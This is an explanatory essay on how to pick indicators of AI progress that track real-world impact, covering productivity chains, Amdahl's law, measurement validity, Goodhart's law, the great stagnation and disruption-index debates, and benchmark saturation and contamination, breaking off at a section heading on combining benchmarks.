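# Choosing indicators of AI progress that track real-world impact

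## What an indicator of AI progress measures

An indicator of AI progress is a measure used as a sign of something harder to observe, such as how capable artificial intelligence has become or how much it has changed the economy. Common indicators include scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule), the computing power used in training, AI companies' revenue, user counts, experiments on workers' productivity, and national statistics such as gross domestic product (GDP). These indicators often support different conclusions. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models quickly reach top scores on hard benchmarks, that several studies of individual workers find meaningful productivity gains while a few find none, and that national productivity figures show little gain. Before modern AI, economists who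 argued over whether innovation had slowed since the 1970s also often differed mainly in what they chose to count.

### The outcomes that "impact" can mean

Impact is a change in outcomes outside the test, and writers on AI use the word for several different outcomes. Output is the quantity of goods and services that a worker, firm or country produces. Productivity is output relative to inputs. Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked, and total factor productivity (TFP) is the output growth that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain. Employment means jobs and hours worked. Welfare is how well off people are, including benefits that nobody charges for and harms, such as exhaustion, that firms don't record in their accounts. The speed of research is how quickly scientists and engineers get new results. It gets special attention in debates about AI because faster AI research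 could produce better AI.

An indicator may predict one kind of impact but not another. If AI lets an accountancy firm do its work in fewer hours, the firm can take on more clients or cut staff. Productivity rises either way, but employment falls only if the firm cuts staff. AI can also speed up work without improving workers' welfare. Fortune (2026) summarised a *Harvard Business Review* study of 200 employees at a US technology company, in which people who used AI saved time on their tasks. Much of that time went into other work, employees took fewer breaks, and most of them worked longer, with a higher risk of burnout.

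The same difficulty arises in research. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, considered how much more research value a researcher creates by producing eight times as much code. The answer depends on how important code is compared with thinking, writing and running experiments, and on whether having more code makes those other activities more or less valuable. Similarly, estimates of exposure cover the tasks AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Wan and colleagues point out that high exposure guarantees neither higher productivity nor job losses. A claim that an indicator "predicts impact" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which outcome the indicator predicts.

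### The chain from capability to impact

A new capability reaches the economy in steps. A model becomes able to do a task, a company builds a product that offers it, people use the product, their tasks take less time, their firms produce more, and eventually national statistics change. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) divides the process more coarsely into invention (new methods, such as large language models), innovation (products that use those methods), adoption (the decision to use a product) and diffusion (its spread through the economy). It argues that each stage has its own speed limits and that transformative effects will therefore take decades. This forecast is contested, but the stages are also useful to people who expect much faster change.

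A capable model may still be too expensive or unreliable to make a useful product. Nobody will buy it if running it costs more than the labour it saves. A model that sometimes succeeds on a test may also fail too often at work. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it will finish a twenty-step job without a mistake only about 36% of the time, assuming that errors are independent and nobody corrects them. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Narayanan, Kapoor and their co-authors proposed in a paper that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind.

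A good product may still have few users. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues review case studies of four sectors and list regulation, skill shortages and high adoption costs among the barriers to use. Wan and colleagues simulated workers using a chatbot and predicted which tasks it would make substantially faster. Recorded use of Anthropic's Claude was low for 79% of those tasks. Apart from inherent limits such as physical work, the main obstacles in their simulations were privacy constraints and proprietary systems.

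AI shortens a task only if checking the output takes less time than the AI saves. Baily and colleagues leave open whether AI makes the writing side of research, such as literature reviews and grant applications, more efficient once researchers count the time they spend on review and editing. A faster task also does not raise a firm's output if the rest of the firm cannot keep up. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas gives the example of a programmer who writes code twice as fast but still has to wait for code reviews, attend meetings and coordinate with colleagues. Removing these delays means reorganising the firm. Executives told Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, that most companies were paying for AI tools but had not yet worked out what to do next. Even when a firm gains, national statistics can stay flat, because its extra sales may be a rival's lost sales, and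 a large improvement in a small industry barely changes the national total.

Economists have followed the chain most closely in software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's internal data on the use of AI tools. It covers more than 100,000 developers and compares each one who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved batches of changes), worked on 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases (packaged versions for users). The number of new apps rose overall in four large app marketplaces, though hardly at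 all in one, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them.

So the same tools look like a seventeenfold gain, a gain of 30% or no gain, depending on where along the chain one measures. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the stages that humans still do, such as reviewing code before it goes into a product. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. A value below 1 means that the two are complements, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Because developers chose whether to adopt the tools, the results may reflect a selection effect (bias from differences between the people measured and those left out), which matching can reduce but not rule out. The data also mostly miss software that companies write for their own use, and they do not show whether people ignored the new apps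 because the apps were poor or because they had not found them yet.

### When AI speeds up part of a job

Much of the shrinkage along the chain is simple arithmetic. Suppose AI does a fifth of a job ten times faster. The other four fifths take as long as before, and the fifth that AI helps with shrinks to a fiftieth, so the total time falls to 0.8 + 0.02 = 0.82 of the original. The worker is 1 / 0.82 = 1.22 times as fast. In general, if a share *p* of the original working time becomes *s* times faster, then

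overall speed = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about parallel processors in 1967.

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Total time, if that share goes ten times faster | Overall speed | Overall speed if that share took no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.82 | 1.22 times | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 0.55 | 1.82 times | 2 times |
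| 80% | 0.28 | 3.57 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 0.145 | 6.9 times | 20 times |

If AI makes 20% of a job ten times faster, the worker completes the whole job 1.22 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast model would raise that only to 1.25. Raising the share to 80% makes the worker 3.57 times as fast with no improvement in the model's speed. A headline figure such as "ten times faster" is therefore of little use for judging the effect on a whole job unless the share is also reported. Going from 80% to 95% nearly doubles the overall speed, so a long period of modest gains could end rather abruptly as AI takes over the last, most difficult parts of a job.

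Checking the AI's output reduces the gain. If checking takes half as long as the task originally did, total time at a 20% share rises from 0.82 to 0.92 and the gain drops to 1.09 times. At an 80% share, the gain drops from 3.57 to 1.47 times.

Economists apply much the same reasoning to whole countries. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) adopts a framework by the economist Daron Acemoglu, in which AI's effect on total factor productivity (TFP) depends on the share of economic activity it affects and the cost saving within that share. If AI cut costs by a quarter in 4% of the economy, TFP would rise by about 1%.

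These calculations all hold the mix of tasks fixed, but in practice people shift towards tasks that have become quicker. METR worked through an example in May 2026. An engineer with an eight-hour day writes four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a program), each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer, still splitting the day evenly, writes four documents and eight pull requests. The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, a gain of 50%. Both are speed gains, which measure how much faster a worker does a given set of tasks. The value gain measures how much more the worker's total output is worth, and it lies between the two speed gains if the engineer allocates time sensibly. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull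 requests, the value gain is 41%.

The gap between the three figures widens as AI improves. If AI cuts the time a pull request takes from five hours to one, they become 67%, 124% and 200%. METR uses the name "Cadillac tasks" for work that people take on only because AI has made it quick. A person who does a lot of this work can report a very large gain in speed but a much smaller gain in value.

### Validity and timing

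Psychologists had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, long before AI researchers did. They call these things constructs, and construct validity is how far a test measures the construct it claims to measure. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) traces the concept to the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl. A test can have low construct validity because it covers only the part of a construct that is easy to score. The standard example in AI is the bar exam, which US law graduates take to qualify. Models pass it, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions.

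Predictive validity is how well a measure forecasts an outcome that was not used to build it. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes this for an AI benchmark as whether the score predicts performance in real deployment. A test can be strong on one kind of validity and weak on another. For example, bar exam scores might predict which models law firms buy, even though the exam represents legal work poorly.

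Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found a split of this kind in data on 421 model configurations and twelve benchmarks, four of them on economic tasks. Zhu used a structural test to look for a separate "economic" ability behind the pattern of scores and, under a rule fixed beforehand, found none. But predictive tests showed that the full set of benchmarks contained information that a single overall index missed. Zhu concludes that researchers should run both kinds of test. The predictive tests only predicted scores on other benchmarks, so they provide no evidence that any of the twelve forecasts output or employment.

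An indicator's timing matters as much as its validity. A leading indicator moves before the outcome of interest, a coincident indicator moves with it, and a lagging indicator moves after it. Benchmark scores can lead, because a model has to be able to do a task before anyone can profit from using it for that task. Productivity statistics lag, sometimes by decades. Baily and colleagues note that engineers had the transistor and the fundamentals of computer design by the end of the 1940s, when computing costs were already falling, but that the surge in productivity from information technology came some fifty years later. Flat productivity figures a few years after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 would fit equally well with a technology that has small effects and with one whose effects have yet to arrive. Because optimists can attribute any disappointing figure to delay, a leading indicator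 is trustworthy only if its users say in advance how long the delay should be.

### Goodhart's law

A good measure can stop working once people have a reason to push it up. The British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse when the authorities used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." (quoted in Quartz, 2026). *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that an AI benchmark is valid only while its scores correlate with the underlying ability, and that optimising for the score weakens that correlation.

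Counts of AI use are just as vulnerable. By 2026 several technology companies were tracking how many tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, each employee consumed. The count was a reasonable sign of adoption while nobody had a motive to inflate it, but rankings gave employees one. At Meta an employee built a leaderboard of roughly 85,000 workers, which recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*. Amazon staff reportedly ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a similar table. Amazon had told them that the count would not affect performance reviews, but several worried that managers were watching it anyway. The companies soon scrapped the tracking, Fortune reported in July, and an Amazon senior vice-president asked staff not to use AI just for the sake of using it. Token totals from those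 months overstate useful work by an unknown amount.

### Three tests for any measure

The same three tests should apply to every measure of AI progress, from a benchmark score to GDP. One is to ask what the measure actually records, which may differ from what its name suggests. A count of lines of code records typing, by a person or a machine, and a productivity survey records how productive people believe they are. In an early-2025 study by METR, participants overestimated AI's effect on task time by an average of 40 percentage points.

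Each method of measuring AI progress leaves something out. METR's comparison of methods notes that benchmarks are easy to repeat but may cover only a narrow slice of tasks, often those that are cheap to score. Randomised experiments control for differences between workers, but they are expensive, and their estimates can be hard to relate to the outcomes people care about. Usage data cover an enormous range of work at low cost but suffer from selection effects, since people tend to use AI where it helps most.

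The last test, what the measure has been shown to predict, is the hardest to pass. A correlation with output, hours or wages is better evidence than a correlation with another benchmark, and a forecast published before the outcome is better evidence than a pattern found in old data.

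## The great stagnation debate and its choice of indicators

The great stagnation is the thesis that technological and economic progress in rich countries has slowed since about 1970. It takes its name from a 2011 book by the economist Tyler Cowen. The debate is a useful precedent for AI because the two sides mostly accepted the same statistics but disagreed about which ones measured progress. They also disagreed about what the figures would have looked like if progress had continued as before.

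### What Cowen, Gordon and Thiel claimed

Cowen argued that the United States had used up the easy gains behind its earlier growth, though he expected a recovery eventually. He relied heavily on median family income, the income of the family in the middle of the distribution, which had grown slowly since the early 1970s. Median income is a good measure of how a typical household is doing but a worse measure of technological progress, because it can stay flat while output per person rises if most of the gains go to the rich.

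In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the Northwestern economist Robert Gordon combined productivity statistics with a detailed history of daily life to argue that the inventions of industrialisation brought benefits that later inventions would never match. *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?* (Cowen and Southwood, 2019) quotes his later calculation that US economic growth fell from 3.2% a year in 1970–2006 to 1.4% in 2006–2016. These figures measure growth in total output, which would fall if the workforce grew more slowly, even if technology improved as fast as ever.

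Peter Thiel, a technology investor, compared the technology people had expected with the technology they got. One version of his best-known line is "They promised us flying cars, and all we got was 140 characters", a reference to Twitter's original length limit. He also thought the world was mostly spreading existing inventions rather than creating new ones. Comparing technology with old expectations requires no statistics, but the result depends on which expectations one picks. Nintil's *The Great Stagnation*, an essay on a research blog, points out that flying-car prototypes existed in 1949. Regulation, noise, heavy batteries or cost may explain why so few people own one. If so, the scarcity of flying cars is poor evidence about the pace of science.

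### What the different measures show

Cowen and Ben Southwood surveyed a wide range of indicators in 2019, though not median income. They preferred total factor productivity (TFP) among the economic indicators. US TFP growth averaged well over 2% a year from 1919 to 1948 and about 2% from 1948 to 1973. It then fell to about 0.5% until 1995, at times reached 2% or more over the next decade, and averaged well below 1% in the years after the 2008 financial crisis.

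TFP misses inventions that work by adding labour or capital. If a new painkiller lets more people come to work, the statistics record extra labour. If a hospital buys tablet computers that make its surgeons more effective, they record extra capital. Cowen and Southwood reply that such errors distort a comparison between periods only if the errors change over time. They concede that the errors may have grown, since societies now invest more in education and in intangible capital, where TFP can miss new ideas. TFP also lags behind new ideas. They write that the output gains of 2018 may come from something people learned in 2004 or even 1983.

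US life expectancy at birth rose by 3.8 years per decade in the first half of the twentieth century and by about 1.8 years per decade after 1950. It fell in 2015 and 2016, probably because of drug abuse and suicide. Cowen and Southwood take the long slowdown as fairly strong evidence that progress in health has slowed. But they also note that the early gains in rich countries came from saving infants and the later ones from extending the lives of old people. Saving an infant adds far more years to the average than curing a disease of 80-year-olds. Life expectancy would therefore have risen more slowly even if medical research had remained as productive.

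Crop yields are physical quantities, so they need no adjustment for prices. Yields of the main grains were growing by 0.9% to 1.6% a year. Between 1961 and 2008, they stagnated, collapsed or never improved on roughly a quarter to two fifths of the land where farmers grew the major crops. Cowen and Southwood call the recent growth rates mildly disappointing, partly because they fall short of 2.4% a year, one estimate of the growth needed to feed the world by 2050. But missing that target doesn't show that progress has slowed. Better evidence comes from a review published by the OECD, which reports that broader measures of technology in US farming also show a slowdown that changes in climate and pests don't easily explain.

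Simple counts make research output look excellent. The volume of scientific publications grows by 8% to 9% a year and doubles about every nine years. But Cowen and Southwood treat publications as a sign of how much society spends on science, which makes slow results look worse. Patent counts have risen too, partly because firms have more reason to file. Economists have therefore built an index of "breakthrough" patents, those in the top 5% for quality, using citations and how much a patent's wording differs from that of other filings. That index fell steeply after a peak in the 1990s. Unlike most indicators in the survey, it has a measured link to a later economic outcome. A rise of one standard deviation in the index is associated with 2% to 3% higher productivity in later years.

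Most of these indicators are growth rates or amounts per person, and totals look much better. World GDP rose from under $10 trillion in 1965 to over $80 trillion by the time of the survey. The physicist Jonathan Huebner took a list of 7,198 important advances in science and technology, divided the number in each period by world population, and found a long decline. The undivided counts show mostly rapid growth. Cowen and Southwood conclude that scientific progress has slowed, but add that the conclusion depends on how much weight one gives to totals. The total is the better measure of how many useful inventions people can now enjoy, because a new vaccine doesn't become less effective when the population grows. Dividing by population makes sense for judging how productive people are.

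### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Economists usually divide by the number of researchers instead of the whole population. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, provide what Cowen and Southwood consider perhaps the strongest single piece of evidence for a slowdown. They define

research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers.

The growth rate is the yearly percentage improvement in whatever the research is meant to improve, such as crop yields. The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the average income of university-educated workers. Dividing by income converts spending into the number of people it could hire, so spending that rises only because salaries rise does not count as extra effort.

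Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, or grows about 35% a year. From 1971 to 2014, the effective number of researchers working on chips rose 18-fold. If we set the 1971 number at 1, research productivity fell from 35 / 1 = 35 in 1971 to 35 / 18 = 1.9 in 2014, an average decline of 6.8% a year, or a halving about every ten years.

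The 18-fold fall depends on how firms' research spending is counted. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, the fall was 8-fold. When they counted only Intel and AMD, it was 352-fold, partly because Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971. All three methods show a fall, so the direction of the result is secure, but its size is uncertain. For crops, the 2017 paper gives a fall in research productivity of about 5% a year, while Cowen and Southwood cite 3.7% from a later draft. A follow-up study that Nintil mentions extended the finding beyond the United States.

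In the chip calculation, Bloom and colleagues assume a constant growth rate of 35%, so the whole fall in research productivity comes from the rising number of researchers. Their most quoted figure, a 41-fold fall in research productivity for the entire US economy since the 1930s, also mostly reflects rising research effort, which grew 23-fold. The rest comes from slower TFP growth, which fell by less than half, so the 41-fold figure does not mean that progress has nearly stopped.

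The number of researchers may also be a poor measure of how much research is done. Cowen and Southwood suggest that scientists now spend more of their time on administration and teaching, and that firms need more of them to adapt ideas to particular products. They point out that researchers' wages have not fallen, which would be strange if each researcher had become so much less useful.

### Constant percentages or constant steps

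The main objection is to treating exponential growth as the normal case. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary from a Washington research centre, calls this odd. It counts 25 doublings of chip density since the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add over 30 million times as many transistors to a given area as the first one did. It should not be surprising that this step takes 25 times as many researchers.

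By the original paper's numbers, chip density doubled every two years for 43 years, which multiplied it by about 3 million. The number of researchers rose 18-fold, so the density each researcher adds in a year rose about 165,000-fold. The same data on chips and researchers therefore imply that research productivity has either collapsed or soared, depending on how one measures it.

An example shows where the disagreement comes from. Suppose a crop yields 2 tonnes per hectare and a team of 100 researchers raises the yield by 1 tonne per hectare every decade.

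| Decade | Yield at start (tonnes) | Yield at end (tonnes) | Gain in tonnes | Gain in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| Second | 3 | 4 | 1 | 33% |
| Third | 4 | 5 | 1 | 25% |
| Fourth | 5 | 6 | 1 | 20% |

Each researcher adds a hundredth of a tonne per decade throughout, so an agronomist who counts tonnes sees steady progress. But an economist who measures percentage growth sees research productivity fall by 60%, from 0.5 percentage points per researcher to 0.2. Keeping growth at 50% a decade would take about 340 researchers by the fourth decade, even though each would still add the same tonnage.

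Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an idea is a convenient one and that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title. They measure ideas by percentage growth because many economic models assume that a fixed number of researchers can sustain a fixed percentage growth rate forever, and they present strong evidence against that assumption. This evidence matters to any government that wants living standards to keep rising by 2% a year, but it doesn't show that researchers have become less inventive.

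The right unit depends on the outcome one cares about. An extra tonne of wheat feeds the same number of people whether it is the third tonne or the sixth, which is a reason to count tonnes rather than percentage growth. Few people want transistors for their own sake, so we can learn little about the benefit to users from either the percentage increase or the number added until someone connects it to what the chips do.

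### Indicators from fields that boomed

Another weakness of chip density as an indicator is that people chose it because it had improved so quickly. Of the thousands of things engineers have tried to improve since 1970, the number of transistors on a chip improved about as fast as anything. Technologies that have just had an exceptional run tend to do less well afterwards, so anyone who picks the fastest improvers of the past and checks whether they are still accelerating will tend to find a slowdown, even if technology as a whole is advancing at the same pace. Memory chip prices fit this pattern. According to Cowen and Southwood, they mostly fell by 17% to 45% a year between 1974 and 2011, but between 2011 and 2016 the yearly change ranged from a fall of 14% to a rise of 2%.

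Fields that are booming now often have no earlier data to compare with. Cowen and Southwood give the example of research into how to run a social network, for which no figures from the 1960s can exist. They accept that comparisons over time may therefore select for the less productive kinds of research. Nintil looks at technologies that have kept improving, such as batteries and solar panels, and adds single-cell sequencing, which didn't exist until 2009. That list has the opposite bias because it consists of recent successes. In forty years, people may cite their flattening curves as evidence of another stagnation.

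The best defence against the selection problem is to use measures that nobody chose for their past success, such as TFP and GDP. Both cover the whole economy, including new industries, and both slowed. Nintil accepts this and disputes only the inference that technology slowed across the board, since weaker institutions or falling birth rates could also have held the economy back. The selection problem therefore weakens the case based on chips and crops, but it does not explain the slowdown in TFP and GDP.

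### Do official statistics miss digital goods?

Some economists questioned the accuracy of the national figures. GDP counts goods and services at their prices, and Google, Wikipedia and Facebook charge their users nothing. If a growing share of what people enjoy is free, GDP could understate growth in output and productivity, and part of the apparent stagnation could be a measurement error. Cowen and Southwood name Hal Varian, Martin Feldstein and Nick Crafts among those who still considered this bias significant in the late 2010s.

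The replies deal with timing, geography and size. US productivity growth first slowed in 1973, two decades before most people had heard of the internet, and free websites can't explain that. It slowed again around 2004, which fits the digital story better. But the economist Chad Syverson found that countries with much smaller technology sectors than the United States mostly suffered slowdowns of similar size. If uncounted digital output were responsible, the slowdown should be largest where the industry is largest. (People in countries with small technology sectors also use free American websites, so this evidence is weaker than it first appears.)

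The size of the shortfall is a stronger argument against mismeasurement. Cowen and Southwood cite Syverson's estimate that the slowdown after 2004 left measured US GDP about 15% below where it would otherwise have been, a loss of $2.7 trillion. The technology sector made up only 7.7% of GDP in 2004, so its uncounted output would have to be roughly twice its measured output to fill the gap. Direct estimates are far smaller. Erik Brynjolfsson and Joo Hee Oh used the time people spend online to value free internet services at about $106 billion a year, well under 1% of GDP.

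Much digital value also enters GDP indirectly, since people pay for phones and broadband to use the free services. Older statistics missed value too, as when the price of penicillin in the 1940s did not reflect the lives it saved. Missed value can explain a slowdown only if the amount missed has grown, and Cowen and Southwood found no good evidence that it had. They add that GDP omits unpaid household work such as cooking and childcare, which was worth about 37% of GDP in 1965 and 23% in 2017. Some of the growth recorded between those years was work that had moved from homes into the market, so true growth may have slowed by more than GDP suggests.

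Free digital services may still have improved people's welfare a great deal. The replies show only that these services can't account for most of the missing productivity growth.

### The dispute over disruptive science

All the measures so far assess science by its economic results or its volume. In January 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published a more direct measure in *Nature*. They analyzed about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and concluded that research had become much less "disruptive", meaning less likely to make earlier work obsolete and send a field in a new direction.

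An earlier version, by Park, Leahey and Funk (2021), in *The decline of disruptive science and technology*, explains their measure, the CD index. For each paper, one takes the later works that appear within five years and sorts them into three groups. Let *I* be the number that cite the paper but none of its references, *J* the number that cite both, and *K* the number that cite only the references. Then

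CD = (*I* − *J*) / (*I* + *J* + *K*).

If six later works cite the paper but not its references, two cite both and two cite only its references, the score is (6 − 2) / 10 = 0.4. The scale runs from −1, for work that consolidates what came before, to +1, for work that displaces it. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. A Nobel-winning 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, which built on established theorems to calculate the structure of electrons, scores −0.22. Between 1945 and 2010 the average score fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. But the number of highly disruptive works hardly changed while the literature grew much larger, so whether there appears to be a decline again depends on the choice between totals and averages.

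On 12 August 2026, *Nature* published a critique by Vincent Holst and his co-authors, three years after they had submitted it. Its title, according to the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), where most of the work took place, is *Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption*. They noticed that when a database has no references on record for a paper, no later work can appear to cite those references. *J* and *K* are then both zero, and the score becomes *I* / *I* = 1, the value for a perfect breakthrough, as soon as one later work cites the paper. Older records are more often incomplete, so the average score starts too high and falls as record-keeping improves.

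*A hidden peak behind the decline in scientific disruption* (Tekreeti, 2026) reports that the problem escaped notice because a rounding error in a plotting program dropped about 970,000 papers with the maximum score from the 2023 study's histograms, although the main calculation included them. Holst's team checked the originals of 100 maximum-score papers that had no recorded references in SciSciNet, an open database, and found that 93 did have references. When the team excluded maximum-score papers from the data in Web of Science, the commercial database behind the main result, 93% of the decline disappeared. Vincent Ginis, who led the research, told VUB that the earlier conclusion lacks a reliable basis, but that this doesn't mean science is becoming more groundbreaking.

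Park, Leahey and Funk replied in *Nature* on the same day. According to INSEAD, the business school where Park works, they found a large and statistically significant decline even with their critics' own model. Their more detailed paper from a year earlier, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), added a control for papers without references and still found that the predicted score fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. That is about the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131). They also objected to the choice of SciSciNet, where 23.1% of works have the maximum score, compared with 4.3% in Web of Science. Of the 100 papers that Holst's team had checked, 48 were also in Web of Science, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there. A work without references is also not always an error, since several founding patents of biotechnology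 cite no earlier patents.

The two sides' results are more compatible than their tone suggests. A fall of 0.082 may be real and important, but it is less than a quarter of the falls of 0.36 and 0.48 in the two fields above. This comparison is rough because the later model also adjusts for changes in citation habits. Missing references probably caused most of the drop in the original charts, but a smaller decline probably remains.

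Other studies don't settle how large it is. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. The studies are not all independent, since twenty use the same database, Microsoft Academic Graph, and Park, Leahey and Funk are among the paper's co-authors. The most useful studies in the list don't use citations. They analyse the text of patents or the rate at which new firms displace old ones, and they also show declines. But The Economist reports an analysis by Alexander Petersen and colleagues, who argue that average scores should fall anyway as the literature grows and papers cite more. After adjusting for this, they found that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. For AI research, one study in the list finds that papers became more disruptive after 2014, while another finds that patents became less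 disruptive over two decades.

Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, decline to take a side in the dispute and attribute its length partly to closed data. The original team could not share its Web of Science records, so outsiders could not simply rerun the analysis. Meanwhile, the finding had appeared in a US government policy paper on how to reorganise research funding.

### What carries over to AI

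Progress on AI benchmarks can also be measured in percentage changes or in fixed steps. Rises from 50% to 55% and from 90% to 95% are both five points, but the first removes a tenth of the errors and the second removes half. Scores can therefore level off while the error rate keeps falling by a steady percentage. People who claim that AI is speeding up or stalling should name their unit and say what path they would have expected at an unchanged pace. They should also distinguish results from results per dollar. If AI companies double their spending every year and their models improve at a constant rate, research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it will fall sharply, but users won't notice a slowdown.

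Programming could become for AI what chip density was in the stagnation debate. It attracts much of the measurement because models have improved quickly at it and results are fairly easy to check. But the pace of progress in programming would not show how fast AI was improving elsewhere, or how fast fields such as medicine and teaching were changing. Fixing a list of indicators in advance, and including fields where AI has so far done badly, leaves less room for such selective measurement.

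National statistics avoid that selection, but they mix technology with everything else that affects an economy, and they register its effects late, as they did with computers (the Solow paradox). If AI's effects also fail to appear, some people will argue that GDP misses the value of free or cheap chatbots. The debate over digital goods suggests how to check this. The uncounted value has to be large enough to fill the gap between expected and measured growth, and it has to have started growing when the gap opened. The gap should also be widest in the places that use AI most.

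The disruption index had passed peer review and several robustness checks before a doctoral student noticed a spike of perfect scores. AI evaluations can contain similar errors, for instance if a scoring program counts a crashed or empty run as a success or a failure. An average score won't reveal this, but the results for individual tasks usually will, if the evaluators publish them.

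## Capability benchmarks and composite indexes

A capability benchmark measures what a model can do under test conditions, which is the first step toward real-world impact. Each benchmark covers only a narrow range of tasks, and most become too easy within a few years. Researchers have therefore tried to combine many benchmarks into one index, and to express a model's ability in a more familiar unit, the time a person needs for the same task.

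### How a benchmark produces a score

An evaluator scores a model on a benchmark by running the model on every task and reporting the average mark. A program can mark a multiple-choice exam by comparing the model's answers with a key, or a programming test by running the model's code and checking the results. Some benchmarks use people or another AI model as markers.

A model's score also depends on how long the evaluator lets it work, how many attempts it gets and which tools it can use. When METR changed its testing software in January 2026, it ran five models on the same tasks with both the old and new software. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), two of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old software.

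Benchmark scores also vary by chance. If a model gets 80 of 100 tasks right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 72% to 88%, and another model that scores 84% may be no better. Zhu reports that Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks in 2025 and found that only 16.0% gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. Only 53.4% presented any evidence of construct validity, such as evidence that a test of "reasoning" measures reasoning.

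### Why scores saturate

A task helps distinguish two models only if one is more likely than the other to succeed at it. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and every leading model answers the same 60 correctly and fails the same 10. All the differences between their scores come from the remaining 30 questions. As models improve, all the leading models answer more of those 30 correctly, until their scores are too close for the test to distinguish them, which is called saturation.

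Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put the argument into a formula:

usefulness of a task = φ(θ − *c*) × (1 − *z*).

Here θ is the task's difficulty and *c* is the ability of the best models. The function φ peaks where the two are equal and falls on either side, so a task is most useful when it is about as hard as the best models can manage. The last term, *z*, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well developers or their models know the task in advance. A task with *z* = 1 is useless even if its difficulty is right. Esposito and Zhang use the formula to organise an argument and did not estimate it from real scores.

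Akhtar and colleagues, whom Zhu cites, examined sixty benchmarks in 2026 and found nearly half of them saturated, with older ones more likely to be. Models passed human level on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, within eighteen months of its release. A flat line near the top of a benchmark is therefore poor evidence that AI has stopped improving. Mistakes in the answer key can also keep scores below 100%. A test on which every model scores zero hides progress until one of them first succeeds.

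Contamination occurs when a model's training data include the test questions, so a high score may reflect memorization. It can exaggerate both the level and the pace of progress. Esposito and Zhang argue that easy questions leak most because people copy them widely, so the trustworthy information comes from a few hard questions that only a small number of experts can write. They want test-makers to publish their procedures but keep questions secret while they are in use. However, this secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty questions. Publishing each model's result on each task, without the question, would be a reasonable compromise.

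### Which work the benchmarks cover

Benchmarks for AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps) concentrate on a small part of the economy. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang et al., 2026) matched 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks to the 1,016 occupations in the US labour market. It found that agent development centres on programming, while employment is concentrated in other kinds of work. Counting jobs understates the economic value of programming, since programmers earn more than most workers, but the paper also found a substantial mismatch between agent development and where economic value is concentrated.

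The right benchmark depends on the outcome being forecast. Coding tests are a sensible choice for forecasting the speed of AI research, which involves a lot of programming, but a weak basis for forecasting total employment, because most people do other kinds of work.

The imbalance also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. Benchmark builders are drawn to code and mathematics because answers are easy to check automatically. This also makes both fields well suited to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for success. Benchmarks therefore over-represent the work at which developers can most easily improve their models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress on harder-to-check work may not have sped up in the same way. A fourth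 measure, WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up, though there were too few early results to rule one out. Tests such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which take their tasks from paid work, include some of the work that other benchmarks leave out.

### One scale for many benchmarks

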